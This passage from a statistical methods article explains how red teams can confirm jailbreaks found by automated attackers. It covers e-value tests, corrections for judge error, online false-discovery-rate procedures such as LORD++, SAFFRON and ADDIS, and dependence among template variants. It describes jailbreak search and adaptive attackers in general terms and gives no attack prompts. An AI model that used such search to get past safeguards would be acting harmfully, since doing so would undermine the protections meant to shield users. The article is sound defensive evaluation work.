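5⁵ × (5/9)³ ≈ 536.

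Ramdas and colleagues explain the method as a series of bets. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets all their money on each response, at odds that are fair if θ = θ0. The gambler does not expect to gain if the null hypothesis is true, so a large fortune is evidence against the null hypothesis.

The proof takes two lines:

1. For any θ, one response multiplies the e-value by 5θ + (5/9)(1 − θ) = 5/9 + (40/9)θ on average, which is at most 1 whenever θ ≤ 0.1.
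2. The responses are independent, so the expected product after n responses is the product of these averages, which is also at most 1.

The same argument works for any θ1 above θ0. It also works for a tester who stops early, because no stopping rule can make fair or unfavorable bets profitable on average. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with an expected value of at most 1 reaches 1/α with probability at most α. A tester with a test level of 0.005 can therefore report a candidate as soon as its e-value reaches 200, or give up at any time. Xu and Ramdas (2023), in *Online multiple testing with e-values*, note that 1/E is also a valid p-value, so procedures designed for p-values can use it.

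Under Ville's inequality, a stronger theorem, the probability that the e-value *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. The tester can therefore compute a p-value from the highest e-value so far. If five successes are followed by three failures, the e-value peaks at 3,125 and then falls to 536, and the peak gives a p-value of 0.00032. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) cautions that this does not permit a tester to change the rest of the experiment or the way of betting. Someone who switches to a different θ1 partway through must continue from the current e-value, not from the peak. The peak is not itself an e-value, because its expected value can exceed 1.

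A test that allows early stopping gives weaker evidence from the same responses. An e-value of 536 corresponds to a p-value of 0.0019, about four times the exact p-value of 0.00043 for the same eight responses. However, the tester can drop unpromising candidates after a few failures and use the saved responses to test others.

The choice of θ1 does not affect validity, but it determines which jailbreaks the test can detect. With θ1 = 0.5, the e-value tends to grow only if θ is above about 0.27. A jailbreak with θ = 0.2 is real by the 0.1 standard, but its e-value will eventually shrink toward zero. A simple solution is to average the e-values for several alternatives, since the average also has an expected value of at most 1. For five successes in eight, the alternatives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 give e-values of about 22, 536 and 81, which average 213. The average is lower than the best of the three,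 but it can still grow for weaker jailbreaks.

The growth rate also shows how many responses a test needs when θ0 is low. Reaching an e-value of 1,000 takes roughly 14 responses on average when θ0 = 0.1 and the prompt works 50% of the time. It takes about 170 when both rates are ten times lower, and about 1,700 when they are 100 times lower. These figures assume that θ1 matches the true success rate.

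### Correcting for judge error

A tester can allow for an imperfect judge by adjusting the threshold. Let s be the judge's sensitivity, the probability that it flags a harmful response, and f its false-positive rate, the probability that it flags a harmless one. A prompt with success rate θ then draws flagged responses at the rate

sθ + f(1 − θ).

The flag rate rises with θ as long as s is greater than f, so testing whether θ is at or below θ0 is the same as testing whether the flag rate is at or below sθ0 + f(1 − θ0). With s = 0.9, f = 0.1 and θ0 = 0.1, the correct null rate is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18.

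Ignoring the correction breaks the guarantee. At a flag rate of 0.18, each response multiplies the uncorrected e-value by 5/9 + (40/9) × 0.18 ≈ 1.36 on average. The expected e-value after eight responses is therefore about 11, but the guarantee requires it to be at most 1. With the corrected null rate and an alternative flag rate of 0.5, five flags in eight responses give an e-value of about 37 instead of 536. The corrected p-value is 0.0065 instead of 0.00043.

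Small errors in the null p-values do limited damage to the false discovery rate guarantee. Robertson and colleagues point out that if null p-values fall below x with probability at most x(1 + ε), the proofs for the main online procedures still hold, with a false discovery rate limit of α(1 + ε) in place of α. Suppose a judge catches every jailbreak but wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, which raises the null rate from 0.1 to 0.109. With eight responses, the factor 1 + ε is largest when all eight are flagged, at (0.109/0.1)⁸ ≈ 2, so a nominal limit of 5% becomes about 10%. With a null rate of 0.18, the same calculation gives a factor of 110, which puts the limit above 100% and makes it meaningless.

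Judge errors also make it harder to find weak jailbreaks. If θ0 is 0.01 and a prompt works 5% of the time, a judge with s = 0.9 and f = 0.1 flags 14% of the responses, compared with 10.8% for a prompt exactly at the threshold. Reaching an e-value of 1,000 then takes about 1,400 responses, up from about 170 with a perfect judge.

Low sensitivity mostly reduces power. *JailMeter* (2026), which counts a jailbreak as successful only if the response shows an understanding of the malicious request and answers it completely, found that the StrongREJECT judge detected 25.7% of successes. With no false positives, such a judge would flag only about 13% of responses to a prompt with θ = 0.5, and the tester would probably miss the prompt. Assuming perfect sensitivity (s = 1) never creates extra false claims, because the null rate rises with s. It also reduces power only slightly when θ0 is low. In the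 main example, it raises the null rate from 0.18 to 0.19.

### Estimating the judge's error rates

To estimate s and f, people label a sample of responses that the judge has also scored. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) calls this a calibration set. The sample must include responses the judge did not flag. *A Coin Flip for Safety* leaves these out of its human labels, so the labels can't show how many harmful responses the judge missed or what share of harmless ones it flagged.

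Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, build the uncertainty of these estimates into the test. They want to certify that a model's failure rate is *below* a limit, so their null hypothesis points the other way, but the same method works for jailbreaks with the sign reversed. If people have labeled n₁ harmful and n₀ harmless responses, the tester adds two terms to the usual variance of the observed flag rate:

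θ0² s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − θ0)² f(1 − f)/n₀.

Suppose n₁ and n₀ are both 50, the re-check uses 50 fresh responses and the test level is 0.05. With the earlier values of s and f, the tester would need a flag rate of about 29%, compared with 27% if the error rates were known exactly. Nearly all the increase comes from uncertainty about f. Their guarantee is approximate and improves with more data. They warn that it may be less accurate when calibration sets are very small or failures are rare, and suggest using exact confidence limits then. They also require testers to choose the judge on separate data, because picking the judge that looks best on the calibration set makes its error rates look too low.

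This correction was designed for a single decision. In a long campaign, the tester would use the same estimate of f for every candidate, so an estimate that is too low makes every test too lenient. Testing more candidates will not average out the error. A cautious tester can instead use an upper confidence limit for f and set s to 1. The table applies this to five flagged responses out of eight, with θ0 = 0.1. The e-values use an alternative flag rate of 0.5.

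| What the tester knows about the judge | Null rate | p-value | e-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| It makes no errors | 0.100 | 0.00043 | 536 |
| It flagged 0 of 100 harmless responses | 0.127 | 0.0013 | 180 |
| s = 0.9 and f = 0.1 exactly | 0.180 | 0.0065 | 37 |
| It flagged 10 of 100 harmless responses | 0.248 | 0.026 | 10 |

The second and fourth rows use 95% upper limits for f, which are about 3% and 16%. Each limit has at most a 5% chance of being too low. If it is, the whole list could be false, so the false discovery rate rises by at most five percentage points. To keep the total at 5%, a tester could use a 99% limit for f and run the stream of tests at 4%. This bound holds only if the calibration set is independent of the re-checks and the limit on f applies to every candidate.

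That last condition is the hardest to meet. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's particular way of responding safely for harm, although such mistakes were rare on other models. They recommend measuring judge performance separately for each target and attack method. Even this may be too coarse, because f can average 10% while the judge flags 60% of the refusals to one prompt. Search tends to select such prompts, so the calibration set should be a random sample of fresh responses to candidates, not of ordinary traffic.

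*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that human labeling errors carry over into the estimates of s and f. Suppose half of the responses are harmful, the judge has s = 0.9 and f = 0.01, and the human labelers miss 10% of the harmful responses but make no other errors. The judge will correctly flag most of the missed responses, but each of those flags will be counted as a false positive. The estimated f will be about 9%, nine times the true value, which makes the test too strict. The test can also be too lenient, because the estimated f will be too low if the same responses mislead both the judge and the labelers. The paper gives a correction for known human error rates, but it assumes that human and judge errors are independent given the true label.

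Imperfect corrections can still be much better than none. In simulations from *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), tests that used a human-labeled subset to correct the judge's scores kept their error rates near the nominal 5%, while uncorrected tests exceeded 5% under several kinds of judge bias.

For a short list of promising candidates, the tester can largely avoid estimating f by having someone read the flagged responses. If a fresh response counts as a success only when the judge flags it and a reader confirms it, a perfect reader would reduce the null rate to sθ0. This is at most θ0, so the uncorrected test is valid however often the judge wrongly flags that prompt's responses. The reader needs to check only candidates that would otherwise be reported, which in the running example means five responses. Readers also make mistakes, but these have less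 effect because the reader sees only responses the judge has flagged. If a reader wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless responses that the judge flags, the null rate is at most 0.105 when f = 0.1 and 0.127 when f = 0.6.

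## Spending an error budget over a stream of candidates

After a re-check produces a p-value, the tester compares it with a test level. Online procedures calculate a separate level α_t for each candidate from the results of earlier ones. The tester has a limited error budget, so a lenient level for one candidate leaves less for the others.

### Alpha-spending

In the simplest procedure, alpha-spending, the tester sets the significance level of every test in advance so that the levels sum to α. The probability of making at least one false claim, called the family-wise error rate, is then at most α, no matter how long the stream runs and even if the test results depend on each other. The FDR is never higher than the family-wise error rate, so it is also at most α.

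We can write the levels as α_t = αγ_t, where the numbers γ_1, γ_2, … never increase and sum to 1. One example is γ_t = 1/(t(t + 1)), which gives 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on.

Infinitely many levels can have a finite sum only if they shrink toward zero. With α = 0.1 and this sequence, the level is 0.05 for the first candidate and about 0.00001 for the hundredth. If θ0 = 0.1 and each re-check uses eight responses, the smallest possible p-value is 0.1⁸, which occurs when all eight are successes. From the 3,162nd candidate onward, the level is below that p-value, so the tester can't report even a prompt that works every time.

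Drawing more responses restores the power, and the number needed depends on θ0. If θ0 = 0.1 and a jailbreak works half the time, an e-value test needs roughly six responses for the first candidate and 41 for the ten-thousandth. If both rates are 100 times lower, it needs about 740 responses for the first and 5,100 for the ten-thousandth. A team with a high threshold and cheap queries might reasonably choose alpha-spending for its stronger guarantee. With a low threshold, a procedure that keeps its levels higher can save thousands of responses per jailbreak.

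### Earning part of the budget back

Foster and Stine (2008), in *Alpha-Investing*, proposed a budget that the tester can replenish. The tester starts with some "alpha-wealth", which must never fall below zero. A test at level α_t reduces this wealth by α_t/(1 − α_t) if it does not lead to a claim, and adds a reward, typically α, if it does. If the null hypothesis is true and the p-value is uniform, the test ends without a claim with probability 1 − α_t, so the average deduction is exactly α_t.

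For example, a failed test at level 0.02 reduces the tester's wealth by about 0.0204. A wealth of 0.1 covers four such failures in a row, and if α = 0.1, each claim adds enough wealth to cover nearly five more.

The reward makes sense because the FDR is the expected proportion of claims that are false. If the limit α is 10%, a list of ten claims can include one false claim, and a list of twenty can include two. Each new claim therefore allows another α false claims on average. The tester receives the reward even for false claims, since nobody can tell which ones they are, and the proofs account for this.

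Alpha-investing lets the tester choose the levels, and some choices work badly. Javanmard and Montanari (2015), in *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate*, simulated one rule on streams where most hypotheses were real discoveries. The wealth grew until the level was close to 1. At such a level, one test that yields no discovery would take more than the entire wealth, so testing stopped and the rule missed the remaining discoveries.

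The same paper introduced LOND, short for "levels based on number of discoveries". It multiplies the alpha-spending level by one more than the number of claims so far:

α_t = αγ_t (R(t − 1) + 1).

LOND's levels are never lower than those of alpha-spending with the same sequence. But γ_t keeps shrinking, and after a long stream even many claims may not offset the decrease.

LORD, or "levels based on recent discovery", restarts the sequence after each claim. Ramdas, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory*, improved it into LORD++. Let w0 be the initial wealth, which is at most α, and let τ_j be the position of the j-th claim in the stream. Then

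α_t = w0 γ_t + (α − w0) γ_{t−τ1} + α (γ_{t−τ2} + γ_{t−τ3} + …),

with one term for each claim made before t. The tester spends the initial wealth according to the sequence γ, and spends each reward according to the same sequence, starting from the next candidate. The first reward is only α − w0 because the false discovery proportion divides by max(R, 1). This is 1 whether there are no claims or one, so the first claim does not make room for any more errors.

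The two procedures differ most just after a discovery that follows a long gap. Suppose α = 0.1, w0 = 0.05 and γ_t = 1/(t(t + 1)), and the tester reports the first and hundredth candidates but none between them. LORD++ then tests the next candidate at level 0.05, while LOND tests it at level 0.00003. LORD++ therefore suits an attacker that finds real jailbreaks in clusters. However, prompts in a cluster may share a template, which can make their test results dependent.

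### Charging less for real jailbreaks and hopeless candidates

LORD++ deducts from the error budget for every test, including tests of real jailbreaks, which can't produce false claims. *SAFFRON* (Ramdas, Zrnic and colleagues, 2018) avoids most of the deductions for real jailbreaks. It deducts nothing if the p-value is at or below a cutoff λ, usually 0.5, and deducts α_t/(1 − λ) if it is higher. A null p-value exceeds λ with probability at least 1 − λ, so the average deduction for a null candidate is still at least α_t. A real jailbreak usually has a small p-value, so testing it usually leaves the budget unchanged.

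SAFFRON deducts too much from the error budget for prompts that almost never work. If θ0 = 0.1 and a prompt's true success rate is 0.01, eight fresh responses will contain no success 92% of the time, which gives a p-value of 1. The average deduction is almost twice the test level α_t. Tian and Ramdas (2019), in *ADDIS*, note that such "conservative" null hypotheses are common in practice, because the truth is rarely exactly at the threshold. They add a second cutoff η, usually 0.5, and lower λ to 0.25. ADDIS ignores any p-value above η and deducts α_t/(η − λ) for one between λ and η. In the example, fewer than two successes give a p-value above 0.5, so 99.7% of these prompts use none of the budget.

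SAFFRON and ADDIS calculate their levels with the LORD++ formula, but they multiply the level by a factor c and move along the sequence γ only after a charged result. For each part of the wealth, the position in γ is therefore one plus the number of charged results since the tester received that part. Both also cap the level at λ.

| Procedure | Results that incur a charge | Factor c |
|---|---|---|
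| LORD++ | All | 1 |
| SAFFRON | p-value above λ | 1 − λ |
| ADDIS | p-value above λ and at most η | η − λ |

The proof for ADDIS requires null p-values to be valid and also to remain valid when divided by η, given that they are at or below η. Exact p-values based on a few responses do not meet this second condition. With eight responses and θ0 = 0.1, every p-value below 0.5 is at most 0.187, so dividing by 0.5 always gives 0.374 or less. A valid p-value would be that small at most 37.4% of the time. Randomized p-values solve the problem but make decisions harder to reproduce. SAFFRON avoids it because it requires only that null p-values be valid given the past.

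### Five candidates by hand

Suppose α = 0.1, γ_t = 1/(t(t + 1)) and five candidates have p-values of 0.0004, 0.30, 0.02, 0.60 and 0.005. The table gives the levels under each procedure, with w0 = 0.05 for the last three procedures and the usual values of λ and η. Bold marks the candidates that the tester reports.

| p-value | Alpha-spending | LOND | LORD++ | SAFFRON | ADDIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
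| 0.0004 | **0.0500** | **0.0500** | **0.0250** | **0.0125** | **0.0063** |
| 0.30 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 | 0.0333 | 0.0250 | 0.0125 |
| 0.02 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0125 | **0.0250** | 0.0042 |
| 0.60 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 0.0067 | 0.0500 | 0.0042 |
| 0.005 | 0.0033 | **0.0067** | 0.0042 | **0.0167** | 0.0042 |

Under all five procedures, the tester reports the first candidate. For the fifth candidate, which has a p-value of 0.005, the alpha-spending level is 0.1/30 ≈ 0.0033, which is too strict. LOND doubles this level to 0.0067 because there has been one claim, so the tester reports the candidate. The LORD++ level is 0.05/30 + 0.05/20 ≈ 0.0042, slightly too low to report it. LORD++ started with half as much wealth as LOND, and by the fifth candidate it has already spent most of the reward for the first claim.

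Under SAFFRON, the p-values of 0.30 and 0.02 do not reduce the error budget, so the level stays at 0.025 and the tester also reports the third candidate. That claim adds to the budget again. Only the fourth result reduces the budget, and the fifth level is 0.5 × (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.1)/6 ≈ 0.0167.

ADDIS does worse because the second p-value, 0.30, lies between its two cutoffs, and ADDIS deducts four times the test's level from the error budget for such values. If that p-value had been 0.70, ADDIS would have ignored it, and the fifth candidate would have passed at a level of 0.0125. Five candidates are too few to show which procedure is best, but they show how much the result can depend on the rules for deducting from the budget.

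### Why the error rate stays below the limit

LORD++ works by keeping an estimate of the false share below α. After t candidates, the estimate is

(α_1 + α_2 + … + α_t) / max(R(t), 1).

A null candidate tested at level α_j becomes a false claim with probability at most α_j, so the sum of the levels tends to overstate the number of false claims. In the five-candidate stream, the LORD++ levels sum to 0.082 and there is one claim, so the estimated share of false claims is 8.2%, within the 10% limit.

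This is enough to control the marginal false discovery rate (mFDR), defined as

mFDR(T) = E[V(T)] / E[max(R(T), 1)],

where E means the expected value. The proof requires each null p-value to be valid given the past, meaning that after any sequence of earlier decisions it still falls at or below α_t with probability at most α_t. Ramdas and colleagues then argue as follows:

1. Given the earlier decisions, the tester falsely reports a null candidate t with probability at most α_t.
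2. The expected number of false claims is therefore at most the expected sum of the levels for null candidates.
3. Adding the levels for real jailbreaks can only increase that sum.
4. The procedure keeps the total at or below α × max(R(T), 1), so E[V(T)] is at most α × E[max(R(T), 1)].

Dividing gives mFDR(T) ≤ α. For SAFFRON and ADDIS, the sum of the charges replaces the sum of the levels. The same argument works because the average charge for a null candidate is at least the probability of falsely reporting it.

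The mFDR divides the average number of false claims per campaign by the average number of claims, while the FDR is the average share of false claims in each campaign's list. Suppose half of all campaigns end with a single claim, which is false, and the other half end with 99 claims, all true. Campaigns then average 0.5 false claims and 50 claims in total, so the mFDR is 1%. The FDR is 50%, because half of the lists are entirely false. Long lists dominate the mFDR, which makes it a poor guide for a team that will act on one short list. This example is extreme. Robertson and colleagues cite simulations in which the two rates were very similar, though they warn that this is not true in general.

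Javanmard and Montanari (2016) proved in *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* that a broad class of these procedures also controls the FDR itself under two further conditions. Each null p-value must be independent of all the others, and the levels must be monotone, meaning that an extra claim never lowers a later level.

The conditions matter because each false claim adds 1/R(T) to the false discovery proportion, and R(T) includes later claims. With monotone levels, a false claim can only make later claims easier, so it tends to come with a longer list and add less to the proportion. Independence ensures that the p-value behind the false claim is not otherwise related to later results. Without independence, false claims might occur mainly in campaigns that find little else afterwards, as in the example of the single false claim.

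LOND doesn't always keep the estimated share below α. In the five-candidate stream, its first four levels sum to 0.11 with only one claim, so the estimate is 11%. LOND still keeps the FDR itself at or below α, by a different argument. If the tester falsely reports candidate t, the final list contains at least R(t − 1) + 1 claims, so that claim adds at most 1/(R(t − 1) + 1) to the false discovery proportion. The probability of such a false claim is at most αγ_t (R(t − 1) + 1), so its expected contribution is at most αγ_t. These contributions sum to at most α. The proof doesn't require independence, only that null p-values are valid given the past.

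### An attacker that learns from the verdicts

An automated attacker may submit prompts similar to one the tester has reported, or abandon an approach that fails and try another. Each candidate then depends on earlier verdicts, which might seem to undermine the tests.

The p-values stay valid even when the attacker uses earlier results to choose candidates, provided every re-check uses fresh responses. Suppose the attacker has seen all the earlier prompts, responses and verdicts when it chooses candidate t. Once chosen, the prompt has a fixed success rate θ. The tester draws eight new responses, and each succeeds with probability θ regardless of what happened before. If θ is at most 0.1, the probability of four or more successes is at most 0.00502, the same bound as for a prompt chosen at random. The attacker's choice can affect whether the null hypothesis is true, but it can't make small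 p-values more likely than they should be when the null is true.

The p-values are therefore valid given the past. This is enough for LOND to control the FDR and for LORD++ and SAFFRON to control the mFDR. Ramdas and colleagues explicitly allow future hypotheses to depend on the current result, as happens when a company plans its next experiment after seeing the last one.

The FDR proof for LORD++ does not cover every adaptive attacker, and some attackers can push the FDR above α. Suppose α = 0.1, w0 = 0.05 and LORD++ spreads each part of its wealth evenly over the next 1,000 tests. The attacker begins with 900 prompts whose success rate is exactly the threshold θ0. In about 4% of campaigns, the tester falsely reports one of them, and the attacker then submits only prompts that never work, so the list of reported jailbreaks remains entirely false. In the other campaigns, the attacker submits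 100 highly reliable jailbreaks and then returns to prompts at the threshold, which produces a list that is about 9% false. If the p-values are exactly uniform at the threshold, the overall FDR is about 13%, although the mFDR stays below 10%. Training an attacker to find jailbreaks does not reward this behavior, and an attacker that follows up its successes will usually do the opposite. A team that wants a guarantee for any attacker can use LOND.

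The tester may also want to stop the campaign at a convenient moment, for example just after a run of claims. Tian and Ramdas prove that ADDIS still controls the mFDR in this case, provided the stopping rule uses only past results and the campaign's expected length is finite. LORD++, SAFFRON and ADDIS do not guarantee the same control of the FDR. Robertson and colleagues describe a newer procedure, supLORD, that controls the FDR at stopping times and also limits the probability that the false discovery proportion ever exceeds a chosen value. It too requires only that null p-values are valid given the past.

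Robertson and colleagues point out that the tester may retest a failed candidate by comparing the same p-value with a later, higher level, as long as the decision to retest depends only on the earlier failure and not on the p-value itself. The second test is still valid because a null p-value is even less likely to be small once it is known to have been too large for one level. The guarantee no longer holds if the tester retests only the candidates that narrowly failed.

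A busy system will run many re-checks at once, which can also cause problems. A tester who stops each re-check when its e-value reaches 1/α_t must know α_t at the start, before earlier re-checks have finished. The review describes versions of LORD++, SAFFRON and ADDIS for overlapping tests. These versions often use stricter levels to allow for the unfinished tests.

### Barren stretches and unearned leniency

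Long runs without a claim use up the wealth. With α = 0.1, w0 = 0.05 and γ_t = 1/(t(t + 1)), LORD++ tests the first candidate at a level of 0.025. If θ0 = 0.1, a candidate needs four successes in eight responses to pass at that level, and a jailbreak that works half the time passes 64% of the time. After 100 candidates without a claim, the level is about 0.000005. The same jailbreak then needs seven successes and passes 3.5% of the time. Ramdas and colleagues call the extreme case "alpha-death", when the wealth is so low that the tester may never make another useful discovery.

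A sequence that decreases more slowly delays the problem. The usual choice for LORD++ makes γ_t proportional to log(max(t, 2))/(t exp(√log t)). After 100 candidates without a discovery, the level is about four times higher than in the example, but for the first candidate it is ten times lower.

Red teams can also counter alpha-death by collecting more responses to the same candidate, an option rarely available in medicine, where each extra observation may require another patient. At a level of 0.000005, an e-value test needs about 24 responses on average to confirm a jailbreak that works half the time, compared with seven at a level of 0.025. Alpha-death therefore mostly means that re-checks need more responses, unless θ0 is so low that the tester can't collect enough of them.

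Success can cause the opposite problem. Javanmard and Montanari observe that "the burden of proof decreases as we reject more hypotheses", so significance levels become more lenient after a productive period. Suppose a campaign finds 100 real jailbreaks, and the developer then patches the weakness behind them. At a limit of 10%, those finds add enough wealth to allow about ten false claims. If all ten occur in the month after the patch and no real jailbreaks are found that month, every report from that month is false, even though false claims make up only 9% of the whole list. Ramdas and colleagues call this "piggybacking".

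They propose an error rate that gradually forgets old claims. For a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, let

R_δ(T) = δR_δ(T − 1) + 1 if the tester reports candidate T, and δR_δ(T − 1) otherwise,

and define V_δ(T) in the same way for false claims. The decaying-memory FDR is the expected value of V_δ(T)/max(R_δ(T), 1). With δ = 0.99, a claim made 100 candidates ago counts about 37% as much as a new one. A modified LORD++ reduces old rewards at the same rate and controls this error rate if the p-values are independent. The researchers simulated 1,000 tests with mostly real effects followed by 1,000 with mostly null ones. Ordinary LORD++ showed a large spike in recent false discoveries after the change, and the modified version greatly reduced it with little loss of power. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* provides a similar modification of ADDIS, so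 *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (2021) may be useful to a team that expects many null candidates far below θ0.

Decaying memory also lets a tester recover from alpha-death. The tester stops testing so that R_δ decays, then restarts with the original wealth once R_δ falls below a small tolerance. With δ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.1, the tester must skip 230 candidates after a single recent claim. This procedure limits the share of false claims among recent ones, but no longer does so for the complete list. If a team restarts many times and most periods contain no real jailbreaks, false claims will accumulate just as they do when it tests each day's batch separately.

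### How many real jailbreaks the procedures find

Robertson and colleagues compared the procedures in simulations of 1,000 independent tests with a 5% limit, averaging the results over 10,000 runs. Each test used one normally distributed measurement, with a mean near −0.5 for null hypotheses and around 3 for real effects. This made the null hypotheses conservative, as most would probably be in a jailbreak re-check.

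Alpha-spending found less than 20% of the real effects, however common they were. LORD++ did substantially better unless real effects were very rare, but it always found fewer than Benjamini–Hochberg, which uses all the p-values at once. SAFFRON found more than LORD++ when more than 5% of hypotheses were real effects, and more than Benjamini–Hochberg when more than 50% were. ADDIS found more than SAFFRON except when nearly all hypotheses were real effects, and it overtook Benjamini–Hochberg once about 20% were.

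All these procedures kept the FDR below 5%. Testing every hypothesis at a fixed level of 0.05 gave an FDR of up to 65% when only 1% of the effects were real. When more than 60% were real, ADDIS found more of them than the fixed level did, because with so many real effects it can test at levels above 0.05 and still control the FDR.

The review also applied the procedures to 172,328 p-values from experiments on mouse genes:

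| Procedure | Discoveries |
|---|---|
| Fixed level of 0.05 | 35,575 |
| SAFFRON | 14,268 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 12,907 |
| ADDIS | 12,558 |
| LORD++ | 8,517 |
| Fixed level of 0.0001 | 4,158 |
| Alpha-spending | 795 |

These p-values are not independent and nobody knows which discoveries are true, so the counts show how lenient each procedure was but not how accurate. They do suggest that the large gap between alpha-spending and the other online procedures also occurs outside simulations.

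If about 5% of candidates are real jailbreaks, SAFFRON and LORD++ would probably perform about equally. ADDIS might do better because many null candidates have success rates far below θ0, but the tester would need randomized p-values. *e-GAI* (2025) adapts LORD++ and SAFFRON to e-values.

The order of the candidates also affects power. In simulations cited by the review, LORD made substantially more discoveries when the most promising hypotheses came first, unless real effects were already common. A red team can therefore re-check the prompts with the best search scores first. The scores can determine the order because the fresh responses don't depend on them, though they can't count as evidence.

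Short campaigns gain less from these methods. Robertson, Wason and colleagues (2022), in *Online error control for platform trials*, simulated medical trials that tested 5 to 20 treatments one after another. When only one treatment worked, ADDIS, SAFFRON and LORD were usually less likely to detect it than a Bonferroni correction, which divides α equally among the tests. LOND did not have this disadvantage. When slightly more than 40% of the treatments worked and came in random order, SAFFRON was more likely than Bonferroni to detect them in trials with more than five treatments, as was LORD in trials with about 15 or more.

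If the tester knows the maximum number of candidates, N, a bounded version avoids reserving wealth for tests that will never happen. It requires only that γ_1 to γ_N sum to 1, for example by setting each to 1/N. If the tester had known that the stream in the worked example would end after five candidates, the LOND levels would have been 0.02, 0.04, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.06, and the third candidate would also have passed. Robertson and Wason (2018), in *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research*, also explain how to change the maximum partway through. The tester keeps the γ values already used and chooses new ones for the remaining candidates so that the total is still 1. Setting the maximum too high reduces power. In the simulated trials, the loss was noticeable for Bonferroni, LOND and LORD, but there was almost no difference for SAFFRON or ADDIS.

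## How attacks that share a template become dependent

An attacker that finds one working template usually submits many variants of it, so the stream of candidates contains long runs of nearly identical prompts. The FDR proofs for LORD++ and SAFFRON assume independent null p-values, and LOND needs null p-values that are valid given the past. Whether a run of variants breaks these conditions depends more on how the tester re-checks the prompts than on how similar they are.

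### Similar success rates are not dependent errors

Suppose 50 variants of one template all have θ = 0.08, slightly below a threshold of θ0 = 0.1, and the tester draws eight fresh responses to each. A variant passes at level 0.05 if at least three responses succeed, which happens 2.1% of the time. If the first variant passes by luck, the second still has a 2.1% chance of passing, because its eight responses are drawn separately. The p-values are therefore independent even though the prompts are almost the same.

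A pass by one variant may still be a good reason to suspect that the others are real. Templates differ in strength, so passes will cluster by template, and the results will be correlated because the true success rates differ. But FDR theory treats each θ as a fixed, unknown number and describes how the p-value would vary if the tester repeated the re-check. Two null variants have dependent errors only if their p-values would vary together across those repeats.

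The same distinction appears in the statistical model that Alotaibi and Ahmed used to compare safeguards:

log-odds of success = α_d + u_i,

where α_d depends on the safeguard and u_i on how readily the target complies with request i. Once u_i is fixed, the outcomes are independent. Results for the same request still agree across safeguards, because all of them share the same u_i. For variants of one template, the template's strength plays the same role.

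Errors become dependent when two re-checks share something that varies by chance. Xu and Ramdas list three common ways this happens: reusing data, testing at overlapping times, and collecting data by a method that links the samples. All three can occur in red-teaming.

### What re-checks can share

Until now, each null hypothesis has concerned one exact prompt. Some testers want to evaluate the template itself, so they define θ as its average success rate over a population of harmful requests and insert a random sample of those requests into it. Reusing one sample for every template saves work, but an unusually easy sample then makes every template look good.

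Medical platform trials, which compare several treatments with one control group, have the same problem. In the trials that Robertson and colleagues simulated, each test statistic is based on a treatment's average result minus the control group's. If the control patients happen to do badly, every treatment looks better. When the groups are equal in size and every treatment is compared with the same control patients, half of each statistic's variance comes from the control group, so any two statistics have a correlation of 0.5.

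For a jailbreak example, suppose a fifth of all requests succeed half the time with any template, and the rest never succeed. Every template then has θ = 0.1. The tester draws eight requests, collects one response to each and requires three successes. A template tested on its own fresh sample passes 3.8% of the time, as it should. If all templates share one sample, the average is still 3.8%, but the results depend heavily on the draw:

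- In 80% of samples, at most two of the eight requests are vulnerable, so no template can pass.
- In about 6% of samples, at least four are vulnerable, and each template passes with a probability of 31% or more.

The correlation between two templates' pass-or-fail results is about 0.22. Giving each template its own random sample of requests removes this correlation. Dividing a small fixed set of requests among the templates instead creates a weak negative dependence, because when one template receives many easy requests, fewer remain for the others.

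Re-checks can also share random numbers. If a tester uses the same eight seeds for two nearly identical prompts, the target may sample nearly the same eight responses, and the second re-check repeats the first. Alotaibi and Ahmed found a similar flaw in an earlier version of their study. Some safeguards had no effect on the search, so attacks that used the same random stream repeated the same search, and their results differed only because of noise in the judge. They now seed every search separately and check that any two runs share at most 2% of their optimized prompts.

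Testing at temperature 0 has a similar effect, because the eight responses are then nearly identical. If the target's most likely response is harmful, a prompt with a low success rate at temperature 1 can pass easily, and variants with the same most likely response will pass too.

A cache, which stores earlier results for reuse, can spread one error across many tests. Alotaibi and Ahmed store the judge's verdict for each exact text so that identical responses always get the same label. This suits their study because noise in the judge's verdicts would otherwise look like a difference between safeguards. But in a re-check, many variants may get the same standard refusal, and if the judge mistakenly labeled that refusal a success, all of them would count as successes.

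The target can change during testing. *A Coin Flip for Safety* leaves out commercial models partly because their providers often update or withdraw them without notice. Suppose a provider's filter fails on one day in ten, and a prompt works 5% of the time on normal days and 55% of the time when the filter is down. Its average success rate is 10%, so it is null at θ0 = 0.1. If the tester draws all eight responses on one randomly chosen day, the prompt gets at least three successes 9.6% of the time, but the p-value for three successes is 0.038. The p-value is invalid because all eight responses depend on whether the filter is down that day, and the filter's state also affects every other variant tested that day. Drawing each response on a separate random day would make the individual p-values valid, but variants tested on the same set of days would still be dependent.

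Dependence of this kind usually fades with time. Zrnic, Ramdas and Jordan (2020), in *Asynchronous Online Testing of Multiple Hypotheses*, call it local dependence, where each p-value may depend in any way on the last few but is independent of those further back. This describes a temporary filter failure well but fits a reused set of requests poorly, since the first and last templates in a campaign may share the same requests.

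### A judge that misreads one template

When attacks are tested on the same sample of requests, each null p-value is still valid on its own. But if the judge misclassifies responses in the style that one template produces, the p-values for attacks using that template are invalid as well as dependent.

Suppose a template leads the target to restate the request before refusing it, and the judge wrongly flags 40% of these refusals. No variant works, so θ = 0 for all of them. Yet each variant has a 68% chance of getting at least three flags in eight responses, and about 34 of 50 variants would pass at level 0.05. A stricter level helps less than it should. Five flags in eight give a p-value of 0.00043, but these variants get at least five flags 17% of the time, about 400 times the p-value.

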